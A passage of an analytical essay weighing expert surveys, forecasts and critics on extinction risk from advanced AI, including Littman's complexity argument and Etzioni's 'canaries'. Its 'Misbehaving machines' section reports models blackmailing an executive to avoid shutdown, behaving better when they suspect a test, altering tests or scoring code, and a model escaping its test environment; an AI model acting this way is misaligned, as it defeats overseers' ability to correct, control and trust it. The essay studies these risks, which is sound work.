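They also cite a study by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways and got answers nearly a million times apart. The lower answers came from people who had first seen the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' 5%, because someone who means one in a million would presumably write 0% or 1%, and because the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The first point is good, but the second is weaker because people already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

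When the researchers assumed that machines would eventually beat people at every task, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

Critics attacked the questions and the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, who had welcomed Musk's money for safety research in 2015 but declined to take this survey. Dietterich thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. The question about good and bad outcomes states that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't, and their medians were no lower. Margaret Mitchell complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others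 pointed to its funders, some of whom support effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so those who replied may have been more worried about AI than those who didn't. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, respondents got $50, and about 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. Most importantly, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and such people are unlikely to fill in a long survey to promote their views on the subject.

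If survey respondents who had hardly thought about the question gave the same number as everyone else, activists can't have produced that number, but expertise can't have contributed much to it either. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough. Grace also concedes that nobody knows how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction and how many of permanent disempowerment. Headlines about a 5% chance of extinction were therefore too strong.

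The survey's results at least look very different from those of a poll of enthusiasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a lightly adapted version of the first extinction question before the event began.

### Why so few researchers name extinction as their main worry

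A larger survey seems to point the other way. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024 from people who had recently posted AI papers online. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%) also came up more often than existential risk.

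The 3.4% figure for existential risk slightly undercounts people worried about advanced AI. O'Donovan and colleagues put answers about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. Together, the four categories account for at most 10.4%, because one answer could fall into several. That maximum would be about level with malicious use. But some alignment answers were about more everyday concerns, such as relying on AI for important decisions, so the true share is somewhere between 3.4% and 10.4%.

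This survey also has a lower response rate than the one it criticises. The reported rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the analysis used responses from about 4% of the people invited. The sample is also broad, including social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other fields.

Even if both surveys were perfect, they wouldn't conflict, because people can assign some probability to extinction and still worry more about something else. If every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% and worried more about misinformation, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and University College London would report that extinction was nobody's main worry. The AI Impacts respondents did express both concerns. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% or 10%, and 86% of those asked said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial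 or extreme concern.

The two results are still hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and someone who took that seriously would probably mention it when asked for their biggest worry. Either researchers don't weigh harms by expected loss, or they don't fully believe their own estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues suspect something like the second. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but a researcher who is very uncertain about extinction hasn't ruled it out.

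### Newer estimates

People forecasting in 2026 have seen far more capable systems than the respondents to either survey had. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a panel of AI experts made forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, given each of two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

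| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 10% chance of losing them is an expected loss of at least 80 million deaths, the same as in the example above. In the slow scenario, the expected loss by 2030 is about 640,000 deaths, less than the certain harm of one million. How much fear is warranted therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves and how far ahead people look.

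The institute also asked about smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median member of the public put it at 35%. The panel's third group, "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, put it at 70%. But in a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, superforecasters were less worried than experts about human extinction from any cause by 2100, putting the chance at 1% against the experts' 6%.

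Some much higher figures include harms that most people would survive. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. Assuming that nobody takes extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities came out highest, at 21.5%. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or damage on the scale of civilisation to something like democracy. Losing $100 billion would be very bad, but most people would survive it, so the 21.5% can't be compared with the 1% in the table.

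The estimates that made headlines in September 2026 came from individuals. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high".

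Averaging these numbers would be misleading, because they have different deadlines and conditions. They also come from people whom reporters quoted because they were alarmed. They do show that some people inside the companies are alarmed, and those people may know about systems the public hasn't seen. But colleagues who talk every day can all make the same mistake. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the people at the leading companies.

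AI researchers may be growing more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. The surveys used different samples and questions, so they are only weak evidence of a trend.

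All these estimates could be badly wrong, and Karger's result suggests by how much. But most are far above 1 in 8,000. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger needs a reason to think the experts' estimates are about a hundred times too high. The best-known attempt to give one concerns how the killing would happen.

### How would machines kill everyone?

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) responded to Coxon's appearance with the television presenter Anderson Cooper. He did so on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's warning became news. Coxon had said that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus defended Coxon against personal smears and thought some of Coxon's claims were true, but considered others speculative and outside Coxon's expertise. He wrote that Cooper "doesn't need to worry about that particular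 scenario".

Marcus objects that nobody has given a convincing account of how very clever machines would kill everyone. He argues, roughly, that without one a forecast of extinction is speculation and shouldn't frighten people. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, had told Scientific American much the same about the survey's questions, which didn't specify any mechanism.

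The objection has force because extinction is much harder to cause than a disaster. People live on every continent and on remote islands, and some spend months at a time in submarines. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. To kill people, a machine would need factories, laboratories, weapons or human helpers as well as intelligence.

Within ten days of the warning, reporters also looked for a mechanism, including Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and Brown (2026) in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The most commonly mentioned route is probably an engineered virus. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make one. The 2026 forecasters thought smaller AI disasters would most likely come from errors in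 critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. All of these could kill many people, but none would obviously kill everyone, so Marcus has a point about literal extinction.

One reply is that people can't expect to know in advance how AI would cause extinction. In 1900 nobody could have explained how a single bomb would destroy a city, because nobody had discovered the physics. A machine much more intelligent than people might likewise find methods they haven't thought of. This is true, but it shows only that the lack of a known mechanism doesn't make extinction impossible, not that extinction is likely. On its own, the argument would support fear of anything sufficiently clever.

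A more useful question is how much the missing mechanism should lower the probability of extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that people lose control of very capable AI. If that AI would then certainly kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 20%. If Marcus's objection persuades this person that the AI would have only a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of extinction falls to 1%. That is a large drop, but a 1% chance of killing about 8 billion people is still an expected loss of 80 million lives. To make the fear unwarranted, the objection would have to show that killing everyone is close to impossible, or be combined with another reason to think people will stay in control.

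An existential risk also doesn't require anyone to die. If AI systems ran the economy, the armies and the power stations, and people could never take back control, humanity would have permanently lost its prospects even if everybody was still alive. The objection about mechanism has little force here, because AI systems would need no exotic weapon. People would have handed over most of the controls themselves.

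Marcus's claim is narrow, since his title is about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also thought a catastrophe by then was very unlikely, putting it at 1% even with rapid progress. Marcus doesn't think AI is safe, however. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that less than a month later Marcus predicted that AI would cause deaths and considered self-regulation by the companies insufficient. His complaint that "end-of-the-world fantasies" have made the situation worse is about whether spreading fear does good, so it could be right even if the fantasies came true.

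### Misbehaving machines

Until recently, arguments about losing control of AI were mostly thought experiments. In 2026, testers recorded many cases of AI models doing things that nobody had authorised. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, had already found similar behaviour when it tested 16 models from several developers in made-up situations. In one, the model had access to company emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and other developers' models often did the same. Some models went ahead even after writing in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

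AI models have also misbehaved in less dramatic ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates them, reported in 2025 that some had altered the tests or the scoring code instead of doing the task properly.

In these cases, some of the models could identify blackmail as wrong and did it anyway. This undermines the common reassurance that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people want and therefore do it. Such behaviour is also more likely if AI is hard to control than if it is easy to control, so the reports should raise people's estimate of the chance of losing control, though nobody can say exactly how much.

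These findings don't show that AI can kill everyone, or that it wants to. A program that cheats to finish its work needn't have any lasting ambition. Testers often switch off safeguards and set up situations in which misbehaviour is likely, so the rates they find don't carry over to ordinary use. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview about the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, Kaplan still rejected the predictions of doom. Good results are also hard to interpret, because models sometimes notice that they are in a test. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model may therefore pass a test because it is well behaved or because it behaves better when it thinks somebody is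 watching.

Paul Christiano takes the more worrying view. He helped invent the technique he criticises, which is training AI on human feedback. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave another warning in November. He argues that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading.

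Good evidence supports the part about gaming. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. This was a real case of the mistake Russell and colleagues had imagined for a robot vacuum cleaner. The step from gaming a score to taking over the world is much less certain, and Christiano puts no number on the "meaningful risk." "The very near term" has no date either, so it will be hard to say when events have proved the warning wrong.

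## Whether the alarm is premature

Many critics of the alarm accept that losing control of advanced AI would be terrible, but think it is too early to worry. Their argument has two premises:

1. Advanced AI is far off or impossible.
2. What is far off does not merit alarm now.

If advanced AI is impossible, nobody needs to fear it. If it is only far off, the alarm is premature only if it is too early to worry about distant dangers, which isn't always true. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, but it isn't premature to alarm a twenty-year-old smoker about it. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, and nobody needs to worry about that now. The difference is that the smoker loses something by waiting, while people today lose nothing by leaving the sun to their descendants. So proving that advanced AI is forty years away would not by itself show that the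 alarm is premature.

In 2015 it was reasonable to believe that advanced AI was impossible or decades away. By late 2026 there is very little reason to believe it is impossible. The claim that it is decades away has become much harder to defend, though some serious people still defend it.

### Littman's argument against an intelligence explosion

Michael Littman of Brown University made the most technical case for the first premise in January 2015, a few weeks after the open letter. He called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction". He thought the idea of an intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence."

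Littman traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to Moore's law, the observation that computers have become exponentially faster since the 1950s. But the best-known argument for an explosion doesn't depend on Moore's law and would still need an answer if that trend ended. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design even better machines.

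Littman then points out that making computers faster takes manufacturing as well as ingenuity, and that production costs have risen exponentially too. He was right about the hardware. Etzioni writes in *The AI white-collar displacement debate* that Moore's law has ended after about fifty years, but that the cost per token (a small chunk of text) of running a language model has been falling about tenfold a year. Better algorithms and competition between suppliers account for part of the fall. The cost of a whole task has fallen more slowly, because the newest models generate far more reasoning text for each question.

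Training has also come to depend less on hardware than Littman expected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. Expensive chips therefore limited progress through more computing power, while researchers made rapid progress through better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the bottleneck Littman described hasn't disappeared.

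Physics also limits how quickly a transistor can switch, and Littman considered the alternatives to silicon highly speculative. But the limit seems unlikely to be close to human ability, so it offers little reassurance. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. The existence of people shows that physics allows human-level intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if it allowed nothing better.

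*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the extinction risk from AI, uses the board game Go to argue that AI progress has no ceiling at human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a favourable case, because a program can play itself millions of times and gets a clear result each time. Progress could be slower in areas without these advantages, but that wouldn't mean it would stop at human level.

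### Hard problems and the travelling salesman

Littman's most interesting argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem with n parts, and another takes 2ⁿ. With 60 parts, the first takes 3,600 steps. The second takes about a billion billion, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second more than 36 years. With 100 parts, the second method would take the same computer roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A faster computer hardly helps, since one 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more parts in the same time.

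Computer scientists usually call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. The class NP contains those where, if the answer is yes, there is evidence that a fast method can check. For example, filling in a very large Sudoku grid may take a long time, but anyone can quickly check that a completed grid obeys the rules.

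A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method can translate every other NP problem into it. This makes the NP-complete problems the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found one in more than fifty years. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved that.

Littman's example of an NP-complete problem is factoring a large number, which would break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. But nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and most specialists doubt that it is, even though nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. One reason for the doubt is that a number's full list of prime factors proves whether it has a factor below a given limit, so both yes and no answers can be checked. If an NP-complete problem had this property, every problem in NP would have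 it, which few experts believe. Peter Shor also showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, and nobody knows how to make one do the same for NP-complete problems. The slip barely affects Littman's argument, because many planning and scheduling problems are NP-complete.

The travelling salesman problem is a better example. A salesman wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. For 20 cities there are 19!/2 possible round trips, or about 60 million billion, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about two years. For 60 cities there are roughly as many round trips as there are atoms in the observable universe. The yes-or-no version, which asks whether any route is shorter than a given length, is NP-complete.

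Yet delivery companies plan their routes every morning, because NP-completeness is about the worst case. If most experts are right, no method can quickly find the shortest route for every possible list of cities. But a method can still be quick on most lists, or find a route that is only slightly too long. In 1976 Nicos Christofides described a fast method whose route is never more than 50% longer than the best one, provided that going through a third city is never shorter than going direct. In practice people do much better than that. By 2006 researchers had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. For about 1.9 million places around the world, they have found a route within about 0.05% of the best possible.

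Machines don't need to solve the worst cases exactly to outdo people, because people don't solve them exactly either. Littman acknowledges that "we cheat" by building a "cartoonish mental model" of the part of the world that interests us and giving up some accuracy. If human intelligence consists largely of good approximations, a machine could be more intelligent by having better ones.

Go illustrates this too. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that perfect play on boards of any size takes exponential time under Japanese rules, so in the worst case the game is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. In 2016, a year after Littman's article, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, without playing perfectly. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof below a given length is also NP-complete, yet through much of 2026 AI systems found proofs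 that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

Computational complexity limits what a superintelligence could do. Some problems are hard even to approximate, so a superintelligence might be unable to break a good cipher or find the best plan in every situation. Stories in which the machine foresees everything are therefore unrealistic, but a superintelligence could still defeat people if it foresaw more than they did.

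The last step in Littman's argument is that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself. This is probably true of a complete simulation, since the computer is part of reality and would have to simulate itself. But useful predictions leave out almost everything. Astronomers can work out the dates of eclipses a century ahead, and weather services simulate the next ten days in a few hours without tracking every molecule of air. A machine trying to outmanoeuvre people would need a more accurate model than theirs, which is a much lower standard than perfect accuracy.

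These steps are arguments against a machine with unlimited powers, but the fear only requires a machine with greater powers than people. Littman's points about cost and difficulty give some reason to expect slower growth than an explosion, but they don't show that advanced AI is impossible or far off.

### What experts expected in 2016

Critics who thought advanced AI possible but distant relied on expert opinion. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure that opinion with a survey, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent the anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work. In its only question, Etzioni quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve"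 it. Eighty (41%) replied.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. According to his article's headline, experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

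Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Bostrom, whose surveys Etzioni was criticising, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level machines. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effects would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Russell had answered Etzioni's survey with "more than 25 years", and was annoyed that this was counted as evidence that he saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell noted that by the same reasoning people should ignore catastrophic climate risks that are more than 25 years away. They also suggested an alternative headline for Etzioni's data, that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

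The criticism is right. The survey also let the fellows give only one answer, so the results don't show how uncertain they were. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would still have chosen "more than 25 years", because they thought a later date was more likely. A 30% chance within 25 years is high for something that might be catastrophic.

Dafoe and Russell argued that the results, properly read, agree with Bostrom's. More than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought human-level AI was less than 50% likely to arrive within 25 years. Bostrom thought their median dates gave too little weight to the chance that it would arrive later. The two sides therefore disagreed much less about dates than about the second premise, that a distant date is reassuring.

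In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his article for bringing new data to the question and said "time will tell" on the rest. He didn't explain in the response how a question about dates could measure beliefs about danger.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), came out in the same month as Etzioni's article. In it, Peter Stone and colleagues found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." They reasoned that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals or was likely to do so soon. Etzioni was one of the panel's 17 members, so the report isn't independent support for his view. The panel was also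 asked about life in a typical North American city in 2030, and its conclusion covered only an imminent threat, so someone could accept the report and still expect a catastrophe in 2045.

The slogan that people remember from those years came from Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But overpopulation on Mars would be gradual as well as distant, and colonists would notice the crowding long before it killed anybody. The comparison therefore assumes that people would see the danger from AI coming and have time to fix it. It also assumes that the worry is about evil, whereas Russell worries about a very capable machine pursuing a badly specified objective.

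### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Nothing so far has refuted the fellows' answers. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026. The six who chose 10 to 25 years have until 2041, and the other 74 could still be right. But AI has improved much faster than the sceptics' descriptions suggested. UW CSE's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Etzioni as writing that AI was at a very early stage and that programs couldn't pass a fourth-grade science test. Five years later, Aristo, a program built at Etzioni's institute, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions it attempted from an eighth-grade science exam.

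Mathematics has seen the most dramatic progress since then. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was produced with AI in November 2026.

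But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof, so a system can try millions of ideas and learn from the ones that work. Business plans and diagnoses are harder to check by computer, so someone who extrapolates from mathematics to other fields is likely to expect too much too soon.

AI research is a more relevant test, because Good's argument depends on it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 23% of the tasks researchers gave them in March and 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI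 researcher by March 2028.

An agent that fails at more than half of these tasks doesn't yet match people at most intellectual work, so on this evidence advanced AI hasn't arrived. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and anyone who says advanced AI is still far off has to explain why this trend will stop. Someone making that claim in 2015 could point to programs that failed fourth-grade science.

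People's forecasts of AI progress have also been too cautious lately. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. By September it was 94%.

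The science writer Philip Ball reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. According to the article's standfirst, most of their predictions have been wrong. The field's history gives this view some support. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Todd's results also support Ball slightly, because company leaders were the one group that expected too much. But one of Ball's own examples, a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, can't be judged yet because the decade isn't over. Todd tallied how forecasts turned out, which Ball didn't do, so Todd's is the better evidence about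 recent forecasts, though it covers only 18 months and mostly things that are easy to count.

Dafoe and Russell cite a failed forecast from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens, and Simon's prediction shows that experts also err in the other direction.

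Forecasts of advanced AI have always varied widely. Slate Star Codex, a blog, described an earlier survey in which some AI researchers were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100. Later surveys also found disagreement, and *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects several of them. In one, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. Those experts could still expect AGI soon, since researchers keep inventing new methods.

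Expert opinion changed direction within 2026. Early in the year, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team had named 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, had pushed the forecast back. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, said that many others had done the same as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. By November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. When expert opinion shifts this much in ten months, no single date deserves much weight, including the late ones.

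### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article, Etzioni proposed a better way to settle the matter than polling experts. He listed "canaries in the coal mines", abilities whose arrival would signal bigger breakthroughs to come and warn people that superintelligence was close. He repeated Ng's remark about Mars and wrote, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct." The list gives us a way to test the claim that the alarm is premature. A LessWrong post, *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know…”*, reprints the full article with a critic's comments between the paragraphs.

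One canary was a program that could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa couldn't help. He doubted that AI was about to take over the world if it couldn't tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag. But when he wrote, other systems could already solve such problems. His example came from the Winograd schemas, a set of puzzles about pronouns, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems had scored above 90% on them by 2019. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which could hold the kind of dialogue Etzioni described.

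Self-driving cars were another of Etzioni's canaries, and the standard he set was human-level driving. Waymo has carried passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020 and has expanded to other cities. Its published comparisons show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But its cars drive only in areas the company has chosen and mapped, while a person with a licence can drive almost anywhere. Whether they meet Etzioni's standard depends on whether human-level driving means driving as safely as people or in as many places.

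Etzioni also listed AI doctors, which would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues as well as read scans. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues at Google had actors play patients and consult either a chatbot or a primary care doctor by text message. The chatbot's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on most measures of quality. The study tested only the interview and the diagnosis, while a doctor also examines patients and takes responsibility for them.

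Etzioni's first canary, the automatic formulation of learning problems, is the hardest to judge. A person learning to drive decides what to practise, notices mistakes and works out how to correct them, and Etzioni wrote that machines couldn't even remotely do this. OpenAI's agents now do parts of it, since they carry out research tasks that involve training other models. But researchers still give them the tasks, and Etzioni meant choosing the problem.

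One of Etzioni's four warning signs, which he calls canaries, has certainly appeared, and the other three have partly appeared. By Etzioni's standard, Ng stopped being "entirely correct" about four years ago.

Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The critic objects that Etzioni chose the canaries precisely because their deaths would mean that human-level AI was getting close. If they are good warnings, the time left after one collapses may be short. Etzioni didn't estimate how long the work on off-switches would take, so he was guessing that there would be enough time.

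### What Littman, Ng and Etzioni say now

None of the three has come to share the alarm, and Littman still jokes about it. In *Man + Machine*, a profile for Brown's alumni magazine, Baek (2025) recounts how Littman asked an image generator for a globe made of paper clips. He was making fun of Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a machine told to make paper clips kills everybody to make more. Littman got a nice picture for his office wall. But an image generator can only make images, so it could not have acted like the machine Bostrom describes.

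Littman's serious doubts are narrower than they were in 2015. In October 2026 he told Scallan (2026), in *From teaching machines to teaching people*, that AI was still "pretty far" from what animals can do just to get around in the world. Learning systems need so much data that they have to see almost every possibility before they can make sensible decisions, and Littman thinks the field is very far behind on household robots. He made an exception for mathematics, where a system can check its proofs and learn from the results, and called that approach "quite effective". If he is right, robots that do housework may be a long way off. But a machine that can write software and persuade people to do things for it can be dangerous even if it can't do housework.

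PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports that in February 2026 Ng still thought AGI was decades away. He defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive. By that definition, a system that proves famous conjectures but can't learn to drive in a few dozen hours, as a teenager can, isn't AGI. Such a system could still be very dangerous, so the risk could come well before AGI as he defines it. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that in September Ng also described the warnings as a wave of public relations meant to shape regulation. Even if he is right about the motives, that isn't evidence about when the risk could come.

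Etzioni's position has moved the most, although he still rejects the alarm. In 2014 he compared the idea of AI acting for its own purposes to a calculator making its own calculations, and a calculator needs no limits on its access. Early in 2026, in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he said of AI agents, "These are still tools", and added that an agent might save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. In October he debated Max Tegmark, and *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026) describes their argument over an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment that summer. They couldn't agree on whether the model had gone rogue or people had made a mistake, but neither trusted companies to regulate themselves, and both wanted each AI system to have only the access its work requires.

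### Whether fast progress becomes an explosion

AI is improving quickly and is doing a growing share of AI research, but nobody knows whether this will lead to an intelligence explosion, which is the most important part of the first premise.

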